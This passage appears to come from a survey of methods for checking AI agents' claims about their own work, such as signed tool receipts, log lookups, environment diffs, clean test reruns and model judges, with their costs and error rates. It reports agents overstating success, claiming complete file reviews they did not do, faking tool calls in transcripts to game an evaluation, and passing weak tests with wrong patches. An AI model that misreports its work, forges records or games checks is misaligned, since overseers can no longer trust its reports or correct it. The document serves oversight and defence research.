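Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, describes proof-carrying messages, a protocol for agents that report to other agents. The sender attaches log entries to each claim. A separate service keeps and signs the log, and the agent cannot write to it. The receiver gives each claim one of three verdicts:

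- *Proven*: an entry written by somebody other than the agent establishes exactly what the claim states.
- *Unproven*: the evidence is missing, consists only of the agent's own word, or shows less than the claim.
- *Failed*: the claim is malformed, its evidence does not pass verification, or the entries do not support it.

The protocol covers only four types of claim: that tests passed, that a named person approved something, that the agent reached a certain network host, and that it wrote a certain file. For tests, the command in the log must match the claim exactly. The protocol also rejects commands that always report success, such as a test command followed by "or else return true".

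Ghosh generated 926 messages from real runs, 712 of them lies. The protocol rejected 626 lies, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10. All ten relied on outdated evidence. In half of them, the sender cited a passing test run, although the code had since changed and the tests had then failed. The protocol marked all 72 claims that rested only on the agent's own report as unproven. Of 78 honest claims with proper evidence, it marked 76 as proven, and the other two involved a web server that had answered with an error page.

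Verification took about a millisecond. The sender waited about a second for the log service, and a message with one claim grew to between 4 and 6 kilobytes. Ghosh wrote both the protocol and the list of lies, and corrected the protocol after a first round in which it accepted 23 of 687 lies. The result therefore shows that the protocol handles known tricks, but is weaker evidence that it would handle new ones.

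Even a proven claim can mean little. "Tests passed" is proven if a particular command ran through a trusted service and reported success, but some test commands report success even when they select no tests. The receiver still has to decide which commands to accept as real tests.

### Who pays for finding the evidence

If a claim comes with a locator, a checker can go straight to the cited entry instead of searching the records for whatever might support the claim. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) makes this point about scientific papers, where an author structures an argument once but every later reader who has to reconstruct it must repeat the work. An agent is in the author's position. It has just run the tests, so it can name the log entry in a few extra words, while a checker might have to read hundreds of entries to find it.

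In training, the developer pays for both the agent's computation and the checker's, so moving work from the checker to the agent saves money only if the agent can do it more cheaply. The agent can usually point to evidence more cheaply than the checker can find it. The saving grows when several reviewers or later agents use the same report.

The three designs divide this work differently. Sauron's investigator finds the locators itself, so the checker does the searching. In Ghosh's protocol, the sender does it. Sun and colleagues tried both arrangements. In their selection experiment, a model extracted claims from finished records. In another experiment, the agent submitted its own claims as it worked and received any counterexamples. With this feedback, the agent solved 73 of 87 command-line tasks instead of 63, but took roughly ten times as long. These results come from a single run per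 task.

Asking for evidence also makes lying harder. If a bare "all tests pass" gets no reward, the agent also needs a log entry, and the easiest way to get one is to run the tests. Training need not penalize an honest agent that forgets its evidence the same way it penalizes a liar. When Ghosh removed the evidence from 60 honest messages, the protocol marked all 60 as unproven and rejected none.

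A pointer can fail even when the work was done. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) describes a check of ten claimed code fixes in a live multi-agent system. For each fix, a program looked for the named piece of code and the place where the rest of the software calls it. Four fixes failed the check, and in two of those, the agent had misidentified where the fix was. Ten claims are too few to estimate a rate, but a wrong location should be corrected differently from an invented fix.

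Agents can also choose evidence selectively. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a case where an agent's signed log passes every integrity test and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway shows four. Other users share the account, so nobody can tell who sent the fourth email. The paper proposes a verdict of "undecidable" and a note of what the operator should record next time. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) addresses selective evidence by committing to a set of records, which makes omissions visible.

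Pointers help less with a claim like "I changed only one configuration file", because no single entry can prove it. The same is true of the claim about the old column.

### What a check costs

The bill for running a check is only part of its price. The average price per claim is:

price = *S*/*N* + *c* + *w* + *q* · *f* · *D* + (1 − *q*) · *a* · *R*

- *S* is the cost of setting up the check, and *N* is the number of claims it will serve.
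- *c* is the cost of one run, including computation and people's time.
- *w* is the cost of waiting for the verdict, such as idle processors or an engineer who cannot continue.
- *q* is the fraction of claims that are false.
- *f* is the false-pass rate, as before, and *D* is the damage from one false pass.
- *a* is the false-alarm rate, and *R* is the cost of the needless rework after one false alarm.

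Checks that use logs take little time per run once the logging exists. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), recording added less than 20 milliseconds to each tool call, or less than 80 with signed checkpoints, and a program verified a 10,000-entry log in about 0.3 seconds.

A check that costs less per run can still cost more overall. Sanayei and colleagues made 637 pairs of recorded runs, each with one clean version and one containing a planted fault. In its standard form, the checker Autorubric reads only the request and the agent's final answer. It cost $0.02 and took 14 seconds per run, caught 51% of the faults, and falsely flagged 68% of the clean versions. The checker Sauron cost $0.21 and took 30 seconds per run, caught 97% of the faults, and falsely flagged 2% of the clean versions.

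The rest of this example is invented. One claim in ten is false. A false pass costs $5, the price of five minutes of an engineer's time at $60 an hour, and a false alarm costs 50 cents. Waiting costs $3.60 an hour. Each check covers 10,000 claims. Autorubric costs $100 to set up, and Sauron costs $1,000.

| Cost per claim | Autorubric | Sauron |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | $0.010 | $0.100 |
| One run | $0.020 | $0.210 |
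| Waiting | $0.014 | $0.030 |
| False passes | $0.245 | $0.015 |
| False alarms | $0.306 | $0.009 |
| Total | $0.595 | $0.364 |

Before counting mistakes, Sauron costs almost eight times as much. After counting them, it is nearly 40% cheaper.

Accepting every claim without checking costs 0.1 × $5 = $0.50, which is less than the Autorubric total. Here *a* + *f* is 1.17, so a reward based on this check would on average favor false claims over true ones. If both kinds of mistake did half as much damage, accepting everything would cost $0.25, against $0.32 for Autorubric and $0.35 for Sauron, so even a very accurate check would not be worth running.

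The comparison puts Autorubric at a disadvantage, because many of the planted faults left no sign in the final answer. When given the full log, it caught 84% of the faults and raised false alarms on 13% of clean versions, but it cost $0.26 per run, more than Sauron. The cost of running a check is therefore a poor guide to its quality.

During training, the price of a check can also rise while the bill for running it stays the same. Zhou and colleagues found that a fixed checker accepted more of the mistakes that stronger models made, so *f* can grow as the agent improves. The damage *D* grows too, because a false pass trains the model to repeat the claim.

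### Where real reports go wrong

How much to spend on each type of check depends on which claims tend to be false. Yang and colleagues sorted 339 false or unsupported claims from real coding sessions into four categories. Some claims belong to more than one category, so the categories' shares of the total add up to slightly more than 100%.

| Problem | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% |
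| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% |
| Evidence credited to the wrong source, object or version | 28 | 8.3% |

The misreported observations include 13 claims, or 3.8% of the total, in which the agent gave a false account of its own actions. The rest are wrong quantities and wrong check results. In the largest category, overstated success, agents most often claimed that work was complete when a required part was missing (110 claims). They also promised behavior that failed under some condition (71) or treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole thing worked (56).

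Agents had done real work before making many of these claims. One agent tested a plugin using a stand-in for the program it was meant to run in. The test succeeded in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung the next time the user tried it. Another agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist, but the code discarded every instruction because each one began with a comment. In both cases, a log lookup would have confirmed that the agent had done the work it described, but would not have shown that the work failed to produce the promised result.

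A lookup could settle at most 73 of the 339 claims, or about 22%, and that assumes it could settle every misreported observation and every case of evidence credited to the wrong thing. Most of the falsehoods in this collection are about what the work achieved or why something happened, and checking those requires at least a careful reading of the code.

A model can do some of that reading. Yang and colleagues' detector, which runs on GPT-6 Astra, found 87% of the unfaithful claims in a set of 2,356 claims (its recall), and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful (its precision). Given only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims, the same model reached 60% recall and 79% precision. In the price formula, the detector has an *f* of about 0.13 and an *a* of about 0.02.

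Those figures cover only claims that the annotators could settle from the records, and the researchers acknowledge that the annotations may share errors with the detector. The figures are good evidence that a model can find contradictions in a record, but they do not show that it could judge a claim that needs a new test.

In a separate sample of 435 ordinary reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. The researchers also found that when users challenged such claims, handling a case took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded time. The median time was 5.6 minutes, so a few long cases raised the average. The recorded time includes the model's responses and tool use, including waits, but not the time users spent reading and thinking. It gives a partial estimate of *D* for falsehoods that somebody catches,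 and those that nobody catches may do far more damage.

The 339 categorized claims include only those that a user challenged and the agent conceded, which probably affects the mix. Users notice when a plugin hangs, but few open a log to check whether the agent ran a command it said it ran. False accounts of actions may therefore be more common than 3.8% suggests. A log lookup takes milliseconds, so it can be worth running even if such claims are rare.

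## Claims that existing records can settle

The first two claims in the maintenance agent's report are about its own actions. It says that it ran the migration script and that it changed only one configuration file. As an agent works, it leaves evidence about such claims in the log of its tool calls and in the files and databases it touches. A checker only has to compare the claim with this evidence, which usually takes milliseconds. But somebody must set up the recording before the agent starts, in a place the agent cannot edit.

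### Looking up a tool call

To check "I ran the migration script", a program searches the log for a call with the matching command, confirms that the call belongs to this run and not an earlier one, and reads the result. The log must therefore record each call's tool name, arguments, output, time and session.

The log also has to show how the call ended. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and sorts calls by outcome. A tool may finish normally, run but return an error, reject the request before doing anything, or crash partway through. Only a normal finish supports the agent's claim. After a crash, the migration may be half done, and someone has to check the database.

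Searching the log takes almost no time. Recognizing that a sentence claims an action is harder. Maxwell tested this on 250 replies, 122 of which made claims that the log did not support. A version that matched fixed text patterns took 0.08 milliseconds per reply but caught only 30% of the unsupported claims. A version that used a small language model trained to spot claims of completed actions took 17.9 milliseconds per reply and caught 97%, but it also raised false alarms on 10% of the sound replies.

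The system did worse on 60 later runs that went through the proxy, catching 25 of 26 unsupported replies but also flagging 13 of 34 sound ones. Six of these false alarms involved tools whose names it did not recognize. The other seven came from honest sentences of the form "I attempted this, but it failed". Maxwell accepts the false alarms because in ordinary use each one leads to only a single retry. In training they would do more harm by taking reward away from agents for admitting failure.

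A missing log entry does not prove that an event didn't happen. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of four coding agents, counted how often Claude Code opened a file of project rules. In one condition, the log recorded Claude Code opening the file in only 23 of 60 steps, but Claude Code loads that file into the model's context without a tool call, so the model had it every time. Likewise, a search for the migration command would find nothing if the agent had started the migration from inside another script.

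### Comparing before and after

The claim "I changed only one configuration file" is mostly about what the agent did not change. To check it, a program must compare the whole environment before and after the run (a diff).

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) scores agents this way on copies of office services such as Slack and Google Calendar. It saves every database table before and after the task, then matches rows by primary key, the unique identifier for each row. A key that appears only in the later copy means an added row, and one that appears only in the earlier copy means a deleted row. A key that appears in both with different contents means a modified row. The agent fails the task if it makes any change the task didn't call for, except to fields on an ignore list, such as the time of the last update.

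The same method works for files, with the path as the key. The maintenance agent's claim is true if the diff shows one modified configuration file and no other changes. But running the tests also writes caches and temporary files, so someone has to decide in advance which changes to ignore.

Comparing is cheap. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, measured 2.92 milliseconds for a comparison of 500 changes. Recording can take much longer, depending on how much there is to save:

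- Small snapshots in *DART* (2026) took 13 and 34 milliseconds in two test domains, and 12 to 15 kilobytes each.
- Archiving a coding agent's whole workspace in *RippleCP* (2026) took 4.4 seconds on average, and about 14 megabytes after compression.

For 10,000 rollouts, the larger kind of snapshot would take about 12 hours of machine time and 140 gigabytes. Training saves some of this work, because rollouts of the same task start from the same state and can share one "before" copy.

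A diff does not show changes to anything outside the snapshot. The archives in *RippleCP* leave out installed packages and build directories, for example, so comparing two of them would not show that an agent had edited an installed library.

### Querying the current state

A program can check a claim about what a database row now holds by reading the row. This requires less recording, but the environment has to stay available until the check runs, and the checker needs an expected value that did not come from the agent. If the agent identifies the row, as with the locators that Sanayei and colleagues use, the program doesn't have to search for it.

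Reading the row is useful even when the tool has reported success, because the reply can differ from the effect. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) explains why. A request can time out after the server has done the work. A compound action can stop halfway and still return a success code. A read immediately after a write can return old data, because many databases keep several copies that take time to agree.

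A query that checks only whether an invoice record exists would accept a half-written one, so it should also check the invoice number and the amount. Because a read may return old data, Mansoor and colleagues allow a third verdict, "unknown", after which the checker waits and tries again.

Even a careful query can miss a side effect. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent marks an invoice as paid, and a trigger (an automatic database rule) also inserts a notification that nobody approved. Reading the invoice row confirms the claim but does not reveal the notification. Their system holds all the changes in an unfinished transaction, compares them with an approved list, and saves them only if they match. This added about a millisecond per task on 18 business tasks. When the researchers switched off the comparison, all 144 planted errors it had blocked in that experiment went through.

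A check can also compare the entire final database with a reference copy. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) does this for 507 business cases and accepts any sequence of actions that reaches the right state. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) shows that scores can be higher when there is no real stored state to check. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 66.7 when text only simulated the updates, and 59.8 on the same tasks when the check examined what the agent had actually stored.

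Like Ghosh's protocol, *VeriCUA* (2026) requires evidence beyond the agent's own word. The agent's completion message can suggest where to look, but establishing that the agent met a requirement takes something like a file read or a database query.

### Receipts the model cannot forge

Checking a claim against a log fails if the agent can write false entries in it. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game an evaluation. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tested ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

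Signed receipts are a defense against this. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system called NabaOS, in which the model requests a tool call and a separate program, the runtime, carries it out. The runtime then writes a receipt containing an ID, the tool's name, the time, the number of results and a few extracted facts, such as the senders of emails. The receipt also contains hashes of the input and the output. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. Finally, the runtime signs the receipt with a secret key:

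signature = HMAC(key, ID | tool name | input hash | output hash | time)

HMAC is a standard function that mixes a message with a key to produce a short code. Anyone who holds the key can recompute the code to check whether it matches. Without the key, producing a valid code for a new or altered receipt is not feasible. The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's ID but never the key, so it cannot produce a receipt for a call it invents in its report. Basu states that the signature also protects the number of results, but the printed formula omits that field, so anyone building such a system would need to include it.

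The agent must not have access to the key. Maxwell keeps the key in a separate process and recommends a separate user account, so that code running alongside the agent cannot read the key file. The agent must also have no way around the proxy, because if it has direct access to a shell, it can act without leaving a receipt.

NabaOS matches claims to receipts by having the model label each claim with its type and a receipt ID. A program looks up the ID, verifies the signature and compares the receipt's details with the claim. The receipt must show three results for "Alice sent you 3 emails" and zero for "no emails found". Models followed the labelling instructions in 85% to 92% of replies, and the system treats unlabelled replies as having no evidence.

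Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 simulated replies in four languages. Of these, 1,200 contained an injected error and 600 were clean.

| Injected error | Share detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact from the tool's output | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a tool result | 82.3% |
| A source the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

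NabaOS raised false alarms on 4% of the clean replies. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the rates for the six types of error average 87%, and the two figures should match because the types were equally common. The system also missed some invented calls, which is odd because looking up a nonexistent receipt should always fail. Those misses probably happened earlier, when the system was identifying the claim in a sentence, which was also the hard part for Maxwell. Real reports may be even harder to check, because Basu made the errors by altering correct replies.

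The check added less than 15 milliseconds per reply. Fetching cited sources again, which Basu proposes for agents whose tool calls the runtime cannot access, takes 200 to 500 milliseconds. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving that a computation ran correctly, take minutes. They prove that a particular model produced the text, but the text can be false even when the computation is correct.

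A receipt from the runtime is of little use to someone who distrusts the company operating the agent, because that company holds the signing key. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the service receiving the call sign the receipt instead. The service encrypts the receipt for the agent's owner and publishes it in a public log. Each receipt is 467 bytes regardless of the action's size, because it contains only hashes of the input and output. On a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and verifying one took 0.28. Figuera did not measure the time to send the receipt to a public log over the network. Checking the signature is a small part of the work. *The Cognitive Continuity Test* (2026) measured 0.165 milliseconds for that step in a different system.

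No services have adopted Figuera's protocol, and an agent that avoids participating services leaves no receipts. The public log could also return ten receipts when twenty exist, and all ten would pass verification. A developer that trains an agent in its own environment needs this protection less, because the developer controls the runtime and can sign the receipts itself.

A receipt only establishes what the tool returned, no matter who signs it. If a faulty server returns "success" after doing nothing, the receipt will still be valid, even though the action never happened.

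### What the logs of file reviews show

Smyth and colleagues used transcripts to check one kind of claim on a large scale. In their test suite, OverclaimBench, agents review a collection of files and write a one-page brief. The five scenarios are a security audit, an infrastructure review, a decision about a software release, a review of mathematical proofs and a plan for a software team's next few weeks. Each has 100 to 519 files and one to four planted defects.

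The researchers tested twelve models, running the eight commercial ones in their makers' command-line tools and the four open-weight ones in Claude Code. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

A program determined which files each agent had "touched". It converted every line to lower case, removed punctuation and extra spaces, and kept the lines that appeared in only one file. A file counted as touched if at least one of its unique lines appeared in a tool result visible to the model or one of its subagents. A search that printed one such line was enough, though listing the file's name was not. This standard is generous, since 17.8% of the runs that touched every file had read less than half of the lines.

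Even so, 774 runs (67.9%) left at least one file untouched. In 80.4% of these incomplete runs, the report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. This share ranged by model from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What happened | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files out and said so | 152 | 76.8% |
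| Left files out and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files out and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Different mixes of scenarios in the two groups may account for part of this difference. But reading clearly mattered, since agents reported 83.2% of defects when all the relevant lines had reached them and 1.8% when they had not. Runs that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their readers knew the review was incomplete.

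Measuring coverage was mechanical, but interpreting the reports required a model. For the 774 incomplete runs, Claude Opus 4.8 read the agent's final reply, any saved report and the list of touched files, then decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it out or claimed a complete review. The same model judged whether each report mentioned each defect. When the researchers repeated the judgement about coverage eight times, 91.1% of runs received the same verdict every time. Most disagreements were about whether an agent had claimed a complete review or just not mentioned the gap. This shows that the model's verdicts were consistent, but not that they were correct.

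Two of the runs show why the judge was necessary. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full, which the transcript contradicts. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote truthfully that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file does not show its contents to the model. Someone has to decide whether a reader would take the sentence to mean that the agent had read them all.

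In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. Among the incomplete reviews, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Misleading reports still fell from 46% of all runs to about 30%, because more agents finished the reading.

These rates come from deliberately demanding reviews. The researchers developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and simpler collections of files did not reliably produce overclaiming. The rates should therefore not be applied to agent work in general.

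The transcripts also cannot show whether an agent examined what it read. When the researchers gave a model a single flawed proof to approve, in the runs where it approved the proof it often restated the faulty step in a corrected form and then reported having checked the argument line by line. Looking up the log would confirm only that the model had received the proof.

### When the record is accurate but the claim is false

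A lookup can also go wrong by confirming something slightly different from the claim. In the case from Yang and colleagues, the agent that pushed its work to the wrong branch had a log entry for a successful push. The checker could have found the error in the records, but only by looking up which branch the pull request used. In another of their cases, an agent changed a form and the code behind it, ran a build that passed, and reported "All changes are in place". The files had changed, but the form was not part of the workflow the user wanted fixed.

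Some claims can be checked only by combining two records. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both development cases. The log contained runs of the program, and the final file existed, but the agent had never run that version of the file. To catch this, a checker has to record a hash of the file at each run and compare it with the hash of the delivered file. In the study's tasks on building and improving agents, agents claimed completion in all nine unsupported reports. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports in which agents admitted partial completion or failure.

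Whether a claim passes a lookup can depend on the exact rule the lookup applies. In *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, a small case study, the platform's operators checked ten code fixes claimed by an agent they also run. Seven fixes passed a timestamp check, and six passed a check that the fix was in the file the agent had named.

The timestamp rule required the file's last change to come at or after the time the agent announced the fix. An agent that repairs a file and then announces the repair fails this test unless someone edits the file again later, and an unrelated later edit would also let a false claim pass. A better rule would compare the file before and after the period when the agent says it did the work.

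In two of the four failures of the location check, the agent had misidentified where the fix was. In a third, the code was in a file with the right name but in a directory the program had not searched. The fourth verdict is disputed, because the code was in the named file and the operators could not reproduce the reason for the failure. The code for all ten fixes therefore existed, so the study is weak evidence that agents invent fixes, but it shows how a poorly specified lookup can reject true claims. The operators never ran any of the code, so even the six fixes that passed the location check may not work.

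## Claims that need something to be run again

The operators who looked up those ten fixes could only have learned whether the fixes worked by running the code. Three of the maintenance agent's claims have the same problem: that all tests pass, that the timeouts came from the connection pool and the new setting fixes them, and that last night's backup will restore. A log is enough to check the first claim if the agent ran the whole suite on the final version of the code and could not alter the output. Without such a log, and for the other two claims, someone has to run something, which can take from a few seconds to several days.

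### Running the tests again

A rerun should start in a clean container, an isolated set of files and programs that behaves much like a separate machine. In the container where it worked, the agent may have installed a missing package, left old files in a cache or edited a test. The suite could then pass there and fail everywhere else. A clean rerun takes six steps:

1. Start a new container from an image, which is a stored copy of all the files it needs.
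2. Install the exact versions of the libraries the project depends on, if the image lacks them.
3. Copy in the agent's final code, with the original tests in place of any the agent changed.
4. Run the whole suite and record the result of each test.
5. Repeat the tests that are known to be unstable.
6. Delete the container.

Preparing the image often takes more work than running the tests. *Scalable Supervising Software Agents with Patch Reasoner* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of seven minutes of human time per image, even with a language model helping. That comes to almost 1,200 hours for 10,000 tasks. SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task version of the software repair benchmark, needs an image for every task. Building them all for the first time can take several hours and about 280 GB of storage, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *SWE-bench Verified* guide.

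Images also go out of date. The research group Epoch AI says the benchmark's build instructions mostly do not fix library versions. An image built today may therefore differ from one built last year, and the build fails if a library has disappeared. Epoch AI built the images once and published them. It also rearranged them so that tasks from the same project share most of their files, which reduced the total size from 189 to 30 gibibytes.

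With these images, Epoch AI ran the whole benchmark in 62 to 73 minutes on one machine with 32 processor cores and 128 GB of memory, or about eight seconds per task, including the agent's own work. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and current agents work much longer on a task, but testing time does not depend on how long the agent worked. Xu and colleagues measured an average of 50 seconds to test one reference solution on a 64-core server. The two figures are compatible because Epoch AI's machine ran many tasks at once.

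Small delays become expensive in training. Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026), in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, calculate that one extra second per rollout adds 278 machine-hours over a million rollouts. At that rate, a 50-second test run adds about 13,900 machine-hours. If a suitable server costs $3 an hour (an assumed price), that is $42,000, or about 4 cents per rollout. Sauron, the model-based checker that Sanayei and colleagues built, cost 21 cents to check one run for a planted fault. Once the image exists, running tests can be cheaper than having a model read the log.

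Some test runs take far longer than the average. A faulty patch can put a program into an endless loop, and the tests then run until they reach a time limit. Xu and colleagues set this limit at 30 minutes, and 29 of 49 validation tasks reached it during their agent's training. If only 5% of patches hang for that long, the average time per test run rises from 50 to about 138 seconds. A shorter limit saves money but makes correct patches fail in projects with slow test suites.

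How long a container takes to start depends on where it runs. Graviet and colleagues compared four kinds of hosting and found that the slowest took up to 110 times as long to start as the fastest. When the job included downloading a code repository and running tests, the ratio fell to about 1.9. A sequence of 150 actions took 23.4 seconds on the fastest kind and 42.5 seconds on the slowest, not counting the model's computation. The researchers all work at Daytona, which sells hosted environments for agents, and a hosted environment started fastest in their comparison.

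Some tests occasionally fail for reasons unrelated to the code, such as a slow network. If each of 1,000 tests has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing at random, 63% of suite runs will contain at least one failure, and a true claim that all tests pass will usually look false. The common remedy is to repeat any test that fails, but this can also let bad code pass. If a timing bug in a patch makes a test fail half the time, the test has an 87.5% chance of passing at least once in three runs. It is safer to measure beforehand how often each test fails on working code, and to allow repeats only for tests that were already unstable.

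### Passing tests and correct code

A clean rerun can show whether the tests pass, but not whether the code is correct. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured how often weak tests would let a model earn reward for a wrong solution. For each of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 tried to write a patch (a set of code changes) that was wrong but passed the tests. Rajan then applied each patch in the task's own container and ran the tests.

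In 14 of the 49 tasks, or about 28.5%, at least one wrong patch passed. This happened on the first round in nine tasks, and in five more after the model had seen why its earlier attempts failed. The model fees for the audit came to $6.04, or about 12 cents per task. Since a developer needs to audit each task only once, this costs very little compared with running thousands of rollouts on a faulty task. A smaller audit of another training set, R2E-Gym, made only one attempt per task and found that a wrong patch passed in 4 of 16 tasks.

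The 28.5% figure could be too high or too low. All 49 tasks came from two of the benchmark's twelve projects, and even a random sample of that size would leave a range of roughly 18% to 42%. Rajan counted an attempt as successful when the tests passed, so the figure is too high if some of the patches the model intended to be wrong were actually correct. But a stronger model than Sonnet 4 might have found holes in more of the tasks.

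Rajan's 28.5% is the share of tasks with at least one known hole, so it would also be a mistake to use it as the false-pass rate *f*, which is the share of wrong patches that pass. An agent honestly trying to fix a bug may almost never write a wrong patch that passes because of such a hole. The holes still matter in training, where they can lead to reward hacking.

Rajan examined 134 submissions to the benchmark to see whether real agents benefit from weak tests. Adjusted for human developers' difficulty ratings, their average score was 14 percentage points higher on the 14 tasks with weak tests than on the other 35. Rajan gives a margin of error of about two points. But every submission attempted the same 49 tasks, so the number of submissions does little to rule out that those 14 tasks were easier in ways the ratings missed.

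Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of the benchmark that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those problems had tests that rejected working solutions, which comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark.

Tests added to strengthen a weak task need checking too. Rajan had a model write extra tests for 11 weak tasks, and a judge model approved the repairs to 10 of them. When Rajan ran 105 new tests on the known correct solutions, 65 failed. One of the failing tests checked that a function decoded special characters, but the function was supposed to encode them. The judge's reasoning about what the tests would do if they worked was sensible, but it missed that many of them were faulty.

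Rajan then ran each new test on the correct solution before showing it to the judge, and asked for another test if it failed. This repaired 9 of the 11 tasks and cost $3.60 in model fees, compared with $5.57 without the extra runs. However, the judge still decided whether each new test would fail on the wrong patch. Running the new tests on the wrong patches too would have settled that, and might have lowered the count of nine.

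### Judging a patch without running it

Often there are no tests to run. Xu and colleagues collected code changes from popular Python projects and found that only 28% of the suitable ones came with tests. Because tests are scarce and images take work to prepare, researchers have trained models that judge a patch by reading it.

Xu and colleagues' model, R4P, reads a bug report and four candidate patches, then names the ones it considers correct. Models that see one patch at a time tend to accept too many, and comparing several helps them notice mistakes. R4P took less than a second per patch on two graphics processors. It judged 72.2% of 1,340 patches correctly, and roughly half of the patches were correct. If its mistakes split evenly between correct and wrong patches, *f* and *a* are both about 0.28, so a correct patch earns 0.44 more reward on average than a wrong one. Training with R4P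 as the only source of reward raised the share of SWE-bench Verified solved by an agent based on Qwen3-32B from about 16% to 26%.

Reading the surrounding code gives a judge more information. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), an agent explores the repository and writes a checklist for the task, weighting each item from 1 to 3. A second model marks each item as met or not, and the patch's score is the weighted share of items it meets. The agent explores the repository once per task, and scoring each patch after that is quick.

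The researchers generated 16 patches per task with Qwen3-32B and picked the one with the highest score. The chosen patch passed the official tests in 40.6% of tasks, compared with 22.6% for a random choice and 51.4% for a perfect one. When they instead had the agent write tests for each task and chose patches by running those tests, the chosen patch passed in only 33.6% of tasks. So running code is not always better than reading it, because the result depends heavily on the tests.

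Some patches passed the official tests but scored badly on the checklist. GPT-5 classified 54% of the items these patches failed as useful objections, such as a missed root cause, and 46% as unhelpful, such as a demand for one particular fix. GPT-5 had also marked the checklists, so people should check a sample before relying on that split.

*Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also sends agents through the repository, but gives the judge a known correct patch to compare with. It reports an AUC of 81.0% on patches for SWE-bench Verified and 72.1% on a second benchmark. AUC is the probability that a judge scores a random correct patch above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 50%. The researchers then trained the same starting model twice, once with rewards from this judge and once with rewards from tests.

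| Benchmark | Before this training | Rewards from the judge | Rewards from tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60.6% | 62.0% | 62.4% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 47.7% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 35.3% | 35.2% | 35.7% |

Zeng and colleagues conclude from the close final scores that their method matches training with tests. But rewards from tests added only 0.4 to 3.6 points, so training with even a mediocre judge would have produced similar scores. A longer training run would be a more demanding comparison, because the model would have more time to find patches that fool the judge. The method's clearest advantage is that nobody has to prepare a separate image for each repository.

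A judge that is good at picking the best patch may still be a poor source of reward. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges that read the full log of an attempt. Using either one to choose the best of several attempts raised the success rate by about 4.5 points. Training with one produced steady improvement, but training with the other became unstable and collapsed.

The two judges differed in AUC and calibration. The better judge had an AUC of 0.764, against 0.669 for the worse one, and its scores were closer to the actual chance that a patch was correct. Picking the best attempt depends only on which one gets the top score, but training uses the score of every rollout. Two judges are too few to show which of the two properties matters more. When used in training, the team's final judge, SWE-RM, added three points to the result from tests alone.

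An attempt can even be scored before it ends. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) stopped each attempt after a fixed number of turns and scored it with a checklist based on earlier attempts at the same task. The trained model solved 51.6% of its test tasks, against 49.7% after training on complete attempts with rewards from tests. Training used 52.7% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process), not counting the earlier attempts behind the checklists. But when one of two attempts had passed the tests and the other had not, the checklist gave the passing attempt the higher score only 60% to 65% of the time. This method also cannot reward or penalize claims, because the agent is stopped before it writes a report.

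None of these judges can replace a test run for checking the claim that all tests pass. At best they predict the result, and a trusted log of a real run provides it faster and with far fewer mistakes. The judges are more useful where no tests exist. They still depend on tests run elsewhere, because researchers used test results to train R4P, the Dockerless judge and SWE-RM, and to build Yao and colleagues' checklists. Xu and colleagues add that R4P, like other fixed checkers, may become less accurate as the agent improves.

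### Runs with and without the change

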